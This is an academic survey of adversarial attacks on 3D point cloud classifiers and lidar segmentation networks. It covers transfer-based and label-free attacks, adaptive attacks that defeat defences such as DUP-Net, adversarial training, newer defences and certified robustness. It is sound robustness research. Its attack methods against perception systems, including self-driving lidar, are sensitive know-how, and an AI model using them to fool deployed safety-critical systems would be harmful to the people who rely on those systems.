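Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, compared which points matter most to different networks, using a saliency method like the one that guides point removal. The important points often coincided, for example at the nose, wings and tail of an airplane. Their attack targets the features that describe such parts:

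1. Run the cloud through the surrogate and record the features at a middle layer.
2. Use gradients to measure how much each feature influences the decision, and turn the results into weights.
3. Move the points to reduce the weighted sum of the features, while also lowering the score of the right label and limiting the Chamfer distance.

With DGCNN as the surrogate, the second of four convolutional layers gave the best transfer. Pang and colleagues argue that the first layer has not yet formed useful features and that the features in later layers are too specific to DGCNN.

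To see what each part of the loss contributes, they removed the parts in turn. PointNet was the surrogate and the budget was 0.18.

| Loss | PointNet | PointNet++, multi-scale | PointNet++, single-scale | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 100% | 13.2% | 14.9% | 0.2% |
| Label and Chamfer | 100% | 11.6% | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| Label and features | 100% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 37.5% |
| All three | 100% | 72.6% | 80.6% | 39.3% |

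Comparing the first and third rows gives the best test of the overfitting explanation. Both attacks use the same surrogate, budget and number of steps, and both always fool PointNet, but only the one that targets features as well as the label score transfers well. Its feature weights still depend on the network's output, so label scores remain useful for finding what to attack.

It's unclear how Pang and colleagues arrived at a success rate of 0.2%, because they describe a test set of 250 objects, in which a single success would be 0.4%. An error of that size would not affect the comparison.

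The attack also transferred from PointNet to six other networks, most of them newer. With a budget of 0.18, it fooled them between 29.2% and 68.1% of the time, while Xiang and colleagues' attack never exceeded 1.8%. With a budget of 0.45, the new attack reached between 43.4% and 84.7%. Like PF-Attack, it moves points only along the surface normals. The shape-invariant attack rules out movement in that direction to make its changes less noticeable.

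### Changing a skeleton of the shape

MAT-Adv moves even further from individual points. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an object by the largest balls that fit inside it. For a long cylinder, the centres of these balls lie along its axis and their radii equal the cylinder's radius. An encoder converts each cloud into 128 balls, each with a centre, a radius and some extra features. A decoder then places eight points on each ball and adjusts them to rebuild the surface.

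The attack changes the balls until the decoded cloud fools the surrogate. At each step it ignores the changes to a random half of the balls, so that success can't depend on a few of them. Ignoring these changes helps most when the budget is large. For clouds built on PointNet and tested on PointConv, a network that applies convolutions to points, it raised the success rate from 20.9% to 40.8% with a budget of 0.45, but only from 18.0% to 20.0% with a budget of 0.18.

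The decoder could cause mistakes even without an attack. To check this, Tang, Gao and colleagues had classifiers label clouds that the decoder had rebuilt from unaltered balls. Accuracy was between 97.6% and 98.6%, at most about one percentage point below the accuracy on the original clouds.

The comparison between the new attack and earlier ones uses ShapeNet Part, a set of 3D computer models in 16 classes, and includes only objects that the networks label correctly without an attack. All the attacks are built on PointNet, the surrogate network. Each table cell gives the success rate for a budget of 0.18, then for 0.45.

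| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100%, 100% | 1.0%, 1.2% | 1.3%, 1.6% | 1.1%, 0.2% |
| AdvPC | 100%, 100% | 15.0%, 18.7% | 11.9%, 14.1% | 6.8%, 7.6% |
| AOF | 100%, 100% | 25.2%, 33.1% | 17.0%, 24.0% | 12.8%, 14.9% |
| PF-Attack | 51.3%, 62.5% | 15.1%, 31.5% | 10.4%, 23.2% | 7.8%, 17.5% |
| MAT-Adv | 81.0%, 99.8% | 29.9%, 54.1% | 29.0%, 48.0% | 20.0%, 40.8% |

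Xiang and colleagues' attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on the network it was built on and at most 3.1% of the time on any other, across both of the paper's datasets, all four surrogate networks and both budgets. MAT-Adv usually transfers best, but on ModelNet10, a smaller relative of ModelNet40, AOF clouds built on DGCNN with a budget of 0.18 fooled PointNet++ 33.8% of the time, compared with 24.3% for MAT-Adv.

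The size of MAT-Adv's lead is uncertain for two reasons. PF-Attack fooled its own surrogate only 51.3% of the time in this test, although He and colleagues reported 100% on ModelNet40 with the same budget, so the rerun may have used poor settings. The budget is also hard to interpret for MAT-Adv, because its decoder creates new points instead of moving the old ones. Tang, Gao and colleagues don't explain how they match the two sets of points to enforce a limit on each coordinate.

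A newer design does not guarantee protection. MAT-Adv clouds built on DGCNN with a budget of 0.18 fooled Point Transformer 16.4% of the time but the newer Mamba3D 60.1% of the time. Transfer rates are higher on ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real-world scans. Both 2025 papers attribute this to classifiers being less reliable on incomplete and noisy clouds, rather than to better attacks.

### Transferring a chosen label

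Most of these tests count any wrong label as a success. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, built on DGCNN with a budget of 0.18. AOF reached the target label 77.2% of the time on DGCNN, but 3.3% on PointNet++ and 3.5% on PointConv. None of the three other attacks they tried exceeded 4.1% on another network.

Yet PointNet++ labelled only 13.6% of the AOF clouds correctly. If its mistakes had been spread evenly over the 39 wrong labels, about 2.2% of the clouds would have received the target label, not far below the 3.3% that did. So the attack still moves clouds away from the right label on another network, but it mostly fails to raise that network's confidence in the target label.

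### Attacks without confidence scores

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *NoPain*, dispense with the surrogate classifier altogether. The attacker needs only a collection of clouds and an autoencoder trained on similar data. The encoder turns each cloud into a list of features $y_i$. The attack then looks for places between these lists where the autoencoder will produce something unusual:

1. Draw random noise vectors x and assign each to the cloud with the highest value of $\langle y_i,x\rangle+h_i$.
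2. Adjust the offsets $h_i$ until every cloud receives an equal share of the noise. This is a form of optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the lowest total cost.
3. Find a neighbouring cloud whose features point in a very different direction. The match jumps abruptly between two such clouds, and Li and colleagues call this jump a singular boundary.
4. Mix the two lists of features and decode the result into a new cloud.

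The mixing weights depend on how close the noise vector is to the centre of each cloud's share. If the vector is three times as far from the neighbour's centre as from the original's, the mixture is three quarters original and one quarter neighbour. The method doesn't use labels or their confidence, and it doesn't run a search for each object.

On ModelNet40, the better of two versions of NoPain fooled PointNet 100% of the time, DGCNN 88.7%, PointConv 82.8% and PCT, a transformer network, 85.7%. AdvPC, with PointNet++ as its surrogate, fooled the same networks between 13.0% and 30.0% of the time and took 6.2 seconds per cloud, compared with NoPain's 0.026. The shape-invariant attack did better than NoPain on PCT, at 91.3%, but worse on the other three. The attacks were not held to the same limit on distortion. NoPain's average Chamfer distances were between 0.0022 and 0.0027, about two to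 four times AdvPC's but similar to those of the shape-invariant attack.

These results show that an attacker can produce clouds that classifiers get wrong without maximising confidence. It is less clear whether the classifiers are at fault, because Li and colleagues describe the clouds as belonging to "mixed categories", so the original label may no longer be right. They also don't report how often the classifiers mislabel clouds that the autoencoder has rebuilt without any mixing, a check that Tang, Gao and colleagues made for MAT-Adv. That check is especially important because the success rate was 100% on PointNet, the network that was hardest for other attacks to fool. On ShapeNet Part, the same version succeeded between 53.3% and 75.0% of the time, so the autoencoder doesn't always cause a mistake there. NoPain also can't steer a cloud towards a chosen label, so it can't replace a targeted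 attack.

3DHacker, a 2023 attack that Li and colleagues discuss, also works without confidence scores, but it queries the network under attack and uses the predicted labels. It adapts a type of image attack to point clouds. The image attacks start with two inputs that have different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them to find where the label changes. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the original distance. The attacks then test small changes near this boundary to find a better example.

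3DHacker does not have to rely on transfer because it queries the network under attack. However, it needs a separate search for every cloud, with many queries that a real system might limit. The labels it gets back also carry some information about confidence, since the label changes exactly where the two leading labels have equal scores, but NoPain doesn't use even this information.

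## Do defences stop these attacks?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a classifier with no defence. A defender can clean each point cloud before it reaches the classifier, or train a classifier that is harder to fool. Many such defences score well in the papers that introduce them, but the scores depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence, and in most tests the attacker didn't.

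### Removing outliers

Since many attacks leave stray points, the obvious defence is to delete them. Statistical outlier removal computes $d_i$, the average distance from each point to its k nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

$$d_i>\mu+\alpha\sigma$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the cloud, and a smaller α makes the filter stricter. Suppose nine points each have an average distance of 0.05 and an attacker has moved a tenth to a distance of 0.35. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so with α = 1 the threshold is 0.17 and the filter deletes only the tenth point. If the attacker instead spreads out all ten points until every distance is 0.06, the standard deviation is zero and the filter deletes nothing.

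The threshold is relative, so the filter also deletes points from clean clouds. If the distances followed a normal distribution, α = 1 would remove about 16% of any cloud's points.

Liu and colleagues tested this filter with k = 10 and α = 1 on their 16 classes with distinctive shapes. They compared it with deleting the 100 points that most influence the network's scores, and with adversarial training, which adds attacked clouds to the training data. The table gives PointNet's error rates. The attack in the last row picks the most influential point at each of ten steps and shifts it by 0.5 along every axis.

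| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outliers removed | Influential points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Ten steps, whole-cloud | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Ten steps, clipped moves | 45.2% | 32.6% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Ten steps, per-point | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| One influential point at a time | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

Removing outliers worked best against all four attacks. It helped even against clipped moves, which can't put points far from the object, so the filter must do more than delete stray points. Perhaps the attack relies on a few critical points and fails when the filter happens to remove some of them.

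Liu and colleagues conclude that point cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers, but their comparison favours the filters over adversarial training. They trained only on single-step attacks, which is probably why adversarial training did so little against the ten-step per-point attack. An attack on a retrained network can also use that network's gradients, whereas none of these attacks took the filter into account.

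### DUP-Net and an attacker who knows about it

DUP-Net, a defence from 2019, adds an upsampling stage to outlier removal. After it filters the cloud with k = 2 and α = 1.1, a network called PU-Net brings the cloud up to 2,048 points. The filter is meant to remove the attacker's changes, and PU-Net is meant to restore a natural surface.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, tested DUP-Net with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. PU-Net is no obstacle, because gradients pass through it and the attacker can treat PU-Net and PointNet as one longer network. The filter is harder, because a decision to keep or delete a point has no useful gradient. The attack deals with it as follows:

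1. Run the filter on the current cloud and record which points it keeps.
2. Compute the gradient through PU-Net and PointNet for those points, as if the filter's choice were fixed.
3. Move the points, then run the filter again.

The table shows accuracy under attacks that took different parts of the system into account.

| Attack designed for | PointNet alone | PU-Net and PointNet | Full DUP-Net | Average L2 change |
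|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet alone | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PU-Net and PointNet | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

DUP-Net's developers tested it with attacks designed against PointNet alone, without the defence's filter. In that test, accuracy was 84.5% under attack, close to the 86.3% without one. When the attack takes the filter into account, accuracy falls to zero. DUP-Net did double the average change the attack had to make, but Sun and colleagues consider the altered clouds almost indistinguishable to the eye.

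Small changes to every point can defeat DUP-Net. PGD cut the defence's accuracy to 5.4% while moving each coordinate by at most 0.01, about a fifth of the usual gap between neighbouring points. Such small movements create no outliers for DUP-Net's filter to delete, and Sun and colleagues found that its upsampling network, PU-Net, is sensitive to them.

### Why blocked gradients look like robustness

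A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack could have found a successful adversarial example had one existed. Suppose a filter deletes any point more than 0.1 from its neighbours, and the label changes once a certain point is 0.08 away. An attack that ignores the filter may push the point to 0.3 to increase confidence in the target label. The filter then deletes the point and the classifier gives the right label again, although the attack would have worked if it had stopped at 0.08. Differentiating the filter doesn't help the attack find the threshold, because the filter's slope is zero on both sides of it.

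This problem is called gradient obfuscation, and it affected image defences before point cloud ones. It can arise inside a network as well as in a separate filter. GvG-PointNet++, a defence from 2020, makes PointNet++ predict a vector from each local region of the cloud to the object's centre. If a vector ends more than 0.08 from the true centre, the network treats the region as tampered with and ignores its features.

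The developers of GvG-PointNet++ tested it with an attack that maximises only the cross-entropy of the right label. The masking of features gets in the way of that gradient. Sun and colleagues therefore added the total error of the arrows, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gather}}$, and maximised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gather}}$$

This attack pushes the network towards a wrong label while keeping the arrows accurate, so the altered regions pass the check. A second attack only maximises the error of the arrows, which makes the network discard so many regions that it can't recognise the object.

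| Limit on the change | Original attack | Wrong label with accurate arrows | Wrong arrows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 0.08 | 25.2% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| L2 of 0.16 | 16.9% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 0.01 per coordinate | 30.6% | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| 0.05 per coordinate | 5.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

These figures are accuracies, so lower is better for the attacker. The attack on the arrows doesn't use the label scores, but it works about as well as the other adaptive attack. Sun and colleagues report a 100% success rate against both defences in their abstract, but for GvG-PointNet++ this holds only when each coordinate is allowed to move by 0.05 or more.

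### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has no separate filter to get around. It chooses the network's weights θ to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y,\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ for the change δ that most increases the loss for cloud x and its correct label y. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting clouds. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical, so training approximates it with a few steps of PGD. If those steps find only weak attacks, the network learns to resist only weak ones.

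Sun and colleagues trained with seven steps of PGD and a limit of 0.05 per coordinate, then tested with 200 steps and the same limit. They changed only the operation in PointNet that pools the features of all the points.

| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% |
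| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Sun and colleagues argue that max pooling does badly because the network learns nothing about a feature from the points that get no gradient from it. Sum pooling spreads the gradient over all the points but gives them equal weight, which makes objects harder to tell apart.

With median pooling, by contrast, PGD needs many more steps to raise the loss, so the seven-step attacks used in training are weak and the network learns little from them. Median pooling almost stopped the earlier one-point attack, but it protects much less against this one, which can move every point and runs for 200 steps.

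The last three methods in the table sort the values of each feature from largest to smallest and learn how to combine them. Because of the sorting, the result doesn't depend on the order of the points. In the four-point example, the first feature has the values 0, 3, 1 and 1, which become 3, 1, 1 and 0. Max pooling uses only the 3, so moving point B left by 0.6 lowers the result by 0.6. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the same move lowers the result by 0.24, and all four points receive some gradient in training. An attacker who moves all four points left by 0.6 still lowers the result by 0.6, so the weights alone don't protect against changes to the whole cloud.

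Sun and colleagues' own method, DeepSym, replaces the weights with a small five-layer network that processes each sorted column. It also adds a linear layer before sorting, because PointNet sets negative feature values to zero and the many tied zeros would make the sorting unstable.

Training with 20 steps of PGD instead of seven raised DeepSym's adversarial accuracy to 47.0%, 28.5 percentage points above max pooling and 6.5 above SoftPool. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The gain from DeepSym also depends on the network. With seven PGD steps in training, it raised adversarial accuracy by 17.5 points on PointNet but by only 5.1 on DeepSets, another network that pools over points.

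Sun and colleagues checked whether DeepSym seemed robust only because its gradients were misleading. They tried three black-box attacks, which don't use gradients, with 2,000 queries per cloud. The seven-step version kept an accuracy of 72% to 73%, higher than under any of the white-box attacks. If the gradients had been misleading, the black-box attacks might have done better than the white-box ones. DeepSym's 47.0% accuracy under PGD is therefore more credible than DUP-Net's 84.5%, but PGD still fools the network more than half of the time.

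### Training on several kinds of attack

Training on PGD attacks prepares a network for moved points, but not necessarily for added or missing ones. In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose hybrid training, which divides each class's training objects into equal groups and attacks each group differently. They used PGD on one group, added points to another and removed points from a third.

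One study tested several defences on eight networks against eleven untargeted attacks. The attacker built every attack on a PointNet surrogate, without knowing the attacked network's weights or its defence. Average accuracy was 67.1% without a defence, 75.2% with outlier removal and 78.4% with IF-Defense, which uses a neural network to reconstruct the object's surface. Hybrid training reached about 79.4%, and combining all three methods reached about 83.5%.

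The figure for hybrid training may be wrong. For four of the eight networks, its printed accuracies against two of the attacks match those of IF-Defense to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

Ji and colleagues chose black-box attacks because real attackers rarely have access to a network's weights. These attacks fairly represent today's typical attacker, but they are weak, since undefended networks were still right two thirds of the time. The experiments also don't test attackers who know which defence is in use, and outlier removal is simple enough to guess.

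### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Reported accuracy under attack is much higher for newer defences than for DeepSym, often with little or no loss of accuracy on clean clouds. The table gives results on ModelNet40. MRPD protects PointCLIP V2, a network that compares a cloud's features with features of the class names, and the other three protect PointNet.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy under attack, before and after | Number of attacks |
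|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-ANC | 86.2%, 87.1% | 39.5%, 78.8% | 5 |
| MRPD | 71.0%, 90.5% | 21.1%, 72.6% | 8 |
| APC | 87.6%, 86.6% | 6.0%, 84.7% | 11 |
| PWAVEP | about 1 point lower after | 1.1%, 76.6% | 5 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the attacks differ so much in strength. An undefended PointNet kept 39.5% accuracy in 3D-ANC's tests but only 6.0% in APC's. Results for the same defence also vary. With adversarial training, PointNet averaged 25.3% in 3D-ANC's tests, which is worse than with no defence, and 76.1% in APC's.

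#### 3D-ANC

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, argue that networks are easy to fool because the features of different classes overlap. They replace the last layer with one direction per class, arranged so that all pairs of directions are equally far apart. For K classes and directions of length 1,

$$w_i\cdot w_j=-\frac{1}{K-1}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

The defence gives each class a direction. The directions for three classes would be 120° apart, and those for 40 classes about 91.5°. Training pulls each cloud's features towards the direction of its own class and away from the average features of the most similar other class. The directions can rotate together during training, which helps with ModelNet40's uneven classes. The defence also removes outliers before classifying a cloud.

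Huang and colleagues report no adaptive attack, and some of their standard attacks were weak. Xiang and colleagues' point-moving attack originally reached its target every time, but in these tests it left the undefended PointNet with 64.4% accuracy. The shape-invariant attack was much more effective against 3D-ANC, cutting accuracy to 53.0% on PointNet and 28.4% on DGCNN.

Replacing the last layer, without the other changes to training, raised PointNet's accuracy under an iterative gradient attack from 1.6% to 78.5%. The new layer may separate the features better, or it could give the right label such a large lead that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, which would hinder the attack. Testing with a margin loss on the logits and a black-box attack with many queries would help show which explanation is right.

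#### Robust prompt distillation

MRPD, from *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only its prompts, which are short lists of numbers that the network receives along with the cloud or the class names. It uses three other models as teachers: an image network that processes depth images of the cloud, a stronger point cloud network, and a text network. Training adjusts the prompts to bring the features of clean and attacked clouds closer to the teachers' features. It uses a teacher's features only when the correct label is among that teacher's top predictions. The teachers are needed only during training, so they add no time to classification.

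The rise in accuracy under attack from 21.1% to 72.6% overstates the gain in robustness, because the prompts also raised clean accuracy by almost 20 points. Adversarial training is a better comparison, with 90.0% accuracy on clean clouds and 65.9% under attack. MRPD was weakest against the two attacks designed to transfer between models, with 40.0% accuracy against AdvPC and 54.9% against AOF.

Gu and colleagues use standard white-box attacks, none designed specifically for MRPD. This matters less than it would for a filter, because an attack that uses the gradients of the network with its prompts already takes the defence into account. The strength of the attacks is a bigger concern, because their version of PGD only reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 71.0% on clean clouds to 63.8%. MRPD's 89.1% accuracy against PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

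#### Adversarial Point Counterattack

APC tries to undo the attack. A small network looks at each point, its neighbours and the overall shape, and predicts a correction C to add to the altered cloud:

$$\tilde S=S'+C(S')$$

APC trains on pairs of clean and attacked clouds. Its loss combines cross-entropy for the right label with the Chamfer distance to the clean cloud and the difference between the two clouds' features. Training uses three kinds of attack, following the idea of hybrid training. When trained on only one kind, APC restored accuracy almost completely against that attack but averaged 74.8% against the others.

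APC takes about 0.002 seconds per cloud, compared with 3.2 for IF-Defense, and can protect a network that it didn't see in training. But when trained with DGCNN and used on PointNet, it averaged 77.2%, less than IF-Defense's 80.6%.

*APC* describes the attacks in its main tests as white-box, but they target the classifier alone, not the classifier together with APC. Such tests can reveal little about a defence, as DUP-Net's results show. In the same experiments, DUP-Net kept 84.8% accuracy on PointNet against Xiang and colleagues' point-moving attack, close to the 84.5% that Sun and colleagues reduced to zero. APC's 86.6% against the point-moving attack could be just as fragile, because its correction network passes gradients, as PU-Net does, and Sun and colleagues have already bypassed the kind of outlier filter that precedes it.

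#### PWAVEP

PWAVEP needs no training. It relies on the idea that attackers who want to stay unnoticed prefer rough, local changes to smooth ones that bend the whole shape. The defence works in four steps:

1. Link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and split the coordinates into smooth and rough components with a wavelet transform, which also records where in the cloud each component is strong.
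2. Score each point by how strongly its rough components affect the classifier's loss and by how unusual the spacing around it is.
3. For the 9% of points that rank just below the top 1%, set the most influential rough component to zero and rebuild the cloud.
4. Delete the top 1%.

On PointNet, accuracy with PWAVEP ranged from 66.5% to 83.8% across five attacks, with an average of 76.6%. A simpler filter, which removes all components above a fixed roughness, averaged 71.9%, so most of the benefit comes from smoothing and less from choosing the right points. PWAVEP also needs the classifier's gradients. When *PWAVEP* replaced them with estimates from queries, accuracy fell by 5.2 points on average and by as much as 19 on PointNet++.

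The main experiments on PWAVEP include no attack designed to defeat it. AOF, which is not among the five attacks tested, is a promising candidate because it makes only smooth changes, and PWAVEP does the least to those. An attacker using AOF would give up some stealth, because large smooth changes visibly bend the object. Attacks that aim to survive reconstruction, such as AdvPC, would be another natural test.

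### What a certified defence proves

All the accuracies above are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can change the label. Gu and colleagues describe PointGuard, a certified defence from 2021 that classifies many small random samples of the cloud's points and returns the most common label.

A simple counting argument shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose an attacker changes r of the n points and each sample contains k points. The share of samples that contain none of the changed points is

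$$q=\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The attack can't affect the votes of these samples. At worst, all the others switch from the leading label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2(1 − q). If the original lead was larger than that, the label stays the same.

With 1,024 points and samples of 16, changing ten points leaves 85.4% of the samples untouched, so the label can't change if it leads the vote by more than 29.3 percentage points. This argument gives no guarantee beyond 43 changed points, even if the vote is unanimous. Samples of 512 points would guarantee nothing, since any given point appears in half of them. The samples therefore have to be small, which makes them harder to classify correctly.

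The guarantee holds however far the changed points move, so it covers one-point attacks that no distance limit would allow. SCP, which fooled PointNet by moving 34 points on average, would also fail if the label led by more than 84 percentage points. But Sun and colleagues point out that this kind of certification depends only on how many points are modified. PGD, GeoA3 and a simple rotation can move all of them, which makes q zero and leaves no guarantee, even if each point moves by only 0.01. The proof also guarantees only that the label won't change, so if the vote already misclassifies a cloud, the wrong label can be certified.

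Sun and colleagues consider certified methods unhelpful in practice because they often provide only a lower bound on robustness. That bound is still useful to a defender, since no attack of the same kind can push accuracy below it. Speed is a more practical problem. Counting every possible sample would take too long, so these methods estimate the vote shares, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. According to *APC*, defences of this type run the classifier 100 to 10,000 times per cloud and require extra training.

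## How does the method change when a network outputs many labels, boxes or words?

A classifier gives a whole cloud one label, so an attacker has only one set of scores to change. The networks in a self-driving car label every point of a lidar scan (segmentation), draw boxes around cars and pedestrians (detection) and follow one of these objects from scan to scan (tracking). Newer models also describe a point cloud in words. Nearly all of these networks compute scores to produce their output, so an attacker can still raise confidence in a wrong answer. But there may be thousands of scores, and the attacker has to choose which to change and how to combine them into a single loss.

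### Segmentation: one loss for every point

A segmentation network gives each of N points its own set of logits. The usual untargeted attack averages the cross-entropy of the right labels and moves the points to increase it:

$$\mathcal{L}(S')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_{i,y_i}$$

Here $p_{i,y_i}$ is the network's confidence in the correct label of point $i$. Because the network combines information from neighbouring points, moving one point can change the predicted labels of many others.

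Researchers usually measure an attack's damage with intersection over union (IoU). For a given class, this is the number of points that the network correctly labels as that class, divided by the number that belong to the class, receive its label, or both. Suppose a scan has 100 car points, and the network labels 80 of them "car" along with 20 points of something else. The IoU is then 80/120, or 67%. The mean over all classes, called mIoU, gives a rare class as much weight as a common one such as road.

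Points that the network already mislabels can dominate the averaged loss. For each point, the gradient with respect to the right label's logit has size $1-p_{i,y_i}$. This is 0.05 for a point that the network labels correctly with 95% confidence, and 0.98 for a point whose right label has a probability of only 2%. If a scan has 950 points of the first kind and 50 of the second, the gradient sizes sum to 47.5 for the first group and 49 for the second. The 50 mislabelled points thus account for about half of the total, although pushing them further from the right label adds no errors. How this affects the movement of the points also depends on the network, but the imbalance tends to grow as the attack succeeds.

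One remedy is a margin loss for each point, which is zero once the point is misclassified. SegPGD, an image attack from 2022, instead starts by ignoring pixels that are already misclassified and gradually gives them as much weight as the others, so they are less likely to become correct again.

In a targeted attack, the attacker has to choose which points to relabel and which labels to give them. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, pick a source class, such as road, and a target label, such as sidewalk. They minimise the cross-entropy of the target label, averaged over only the points in the source class. Points that already have the target label contribute little to the gradient of this loss.

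In the one scene that Bouras and colleagues show, the attack changed 35.8% of the area that the network had labelled "road" to "sidewalk" and 13.1% to other labels, leaving 51.1% as "road". It also changed some labels outside the road, because the loss doesn't cover those areas. An attacker who wants the rest of the scene to look normal would need a second loss term that preserves its labels.

### When moving a point changes the network

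Most of a large scan is empty space, so sparse 3D networks divide the scan into small cubes, or voxels, and compute only in those that contain points. With 5 cm voxels, moving a point from 4.9 cm to 5.1 cm along an axis shifts it from the first voxel to the second. If it was the only point in the first voxel, the network stops computing there.

An ordinary gradient treats the set of occupied voxels as fixed. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*, call this a lagged gradient, because it describes the network as it was before the step. They write the output of each voxel as its occupancy o, which is 0 or 1, times the result Φ of the computation there. The product rule then gives

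$$\frac{\partial (o\,\Phi)}{\partial x}=o\,\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial o}{\partial x}\,\Phi$$

An ordinary attack uses only the first term. The second describes what happens when a voxel switches on or off, but o jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope. Tao and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth approximation:

$$r_n=\prod_{k=1}^{3}\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(d_{nk}-0.5)}},\qquad \hat o=1-\prod_n(1-r_n)$$

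$d_{nk}$ is the distance of point n from the voxel's centre along axis k, in voxel widths, and λ sets the steepness. With λ = 20, $r_n$ is almost 1 at the centre, 0.5 in the middle of a face and 0.12 at a tenth of a voxel width beyond that face. The second formula combines the points, so two points with $r_n$ = 0.5 give an occupancy of 0.75. The attack also includes nearby empty voxels that a point could enter at the next step.

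The table shows mIoU under untargeted attacks that limit how far each coordinate may move. ScanNet and S3DIS contain indoor scenes, and SemanticKITTI contains lidar scans of streets.

| Dataset | No attack | 1 cm, ordinary gradient | 1 cm, new gradient | 5 cm, ordinary gradient | 5 cm, new gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet | 72.22 | 55.51 | 10.87 | 8.70 | 2.78 |
| S3DIS | 65.47 | 52.35 | 39.65 | 21.21 | 7.45 |
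| SemanticKITTI | 66.91 | 29.77 | 29.13 | 9.17 | 8.50 |

On ScanNet the network looks fairly robust to 1 cm changes until the attack takes occupancy into account. On SemanticKITTI the new gradient makes almost no difference. Tao and colleagues attribute this contrast to the networks' inputs. The SemanticKITTI network receives the coordinates as features, so an ordinary gradient can reach them directly. In the two indoor datasets the features are only colours, and the coordinates matter mainly because they determine which voxels are occupied.

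A poor smooth approximation can make the attack weaker than one using the ordinary gradient. When Tao and colleagues used bilinear interpolation instead, a 1 cm attack on ScanNet did less damage than the ordinary gradient, leaving an mIoU of 60.21. DUP-Net's outlier filter also gave attackers a misleading gradient, but here the misleading gradient comes from a design meant to save computation.

### Why 3D changes can vanish in a range image

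Many lidar segmentation networks work on a range image, a flat picture of the scan. Its rows and columns correspond to the sensor's vertical and horizontal viewing angles, and each pixel stores the distance to the point in that direction. If 1,024 columns cover a full circle, each is 0.35° wide, or about 12 cm at 20 m.

If an attacker moves a point at that distance 5 cm sideways, the point often stays in the same pixel, and its distance from the sensor changes by less than a tenth of a millimetre, so the network's input barely changes. If the point does cross into the next pixel, it may leave a gap or collide with another point, and an ordinary gradient predicts neither. Moving the point 5 cm towards the sensor instead changes the stored distance by the full 5 cm.

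Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on the 3D points with attacks on the range image in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*. Their network's IoU was 0.527 without an attack, 0.444 when they changed the points before projection and 0.365 when they changed the range image directly. The gap between the two attacks depends on how their limits compare, since limiting how far a point moves is different from limiting how much a pixel changes.

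An attacker with access to the 3D points could in principle match this result, because changing a pixel's distance is the same as sliding its point along the laser beam. But the 3D attack needs a gradient that takes the projection into account, or it will waste much of its budget on sideways movement.

Gkillas and colleagues also designed a defence, DU-AP, which cleans the range image before segmentation. It alternates five times between a step that smooths the image while keeping it close to the input and a small network that removes noise. On SemanticPOSS, a set of scans from a university campus, it restored 57% to 59% of the IoU lost to attacks of three strengths. It has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 5 million for a rival defence that restored less. However, the attack they define uses only the segmentation network's gradients, so it doesn't take DU-AP into account. DUP-Net also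 looked strong until it was tested against an attack that took the defence into account.

### Segmentation attacks in 2026

*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for running such tests on different networks. Each network stays in its own software environment, and the tool requests information about the network, its predictions and, in white-box attacks, its gradients.

For segmentation, LiDAR-SHIELD attacks the range image. The results below are for LENet, a small range-image network, on SemanticKITTI.

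| Attack | Limit per pixel | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.7 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.1 | 43.9 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.3 | 38.3 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.5 | 34.7 |
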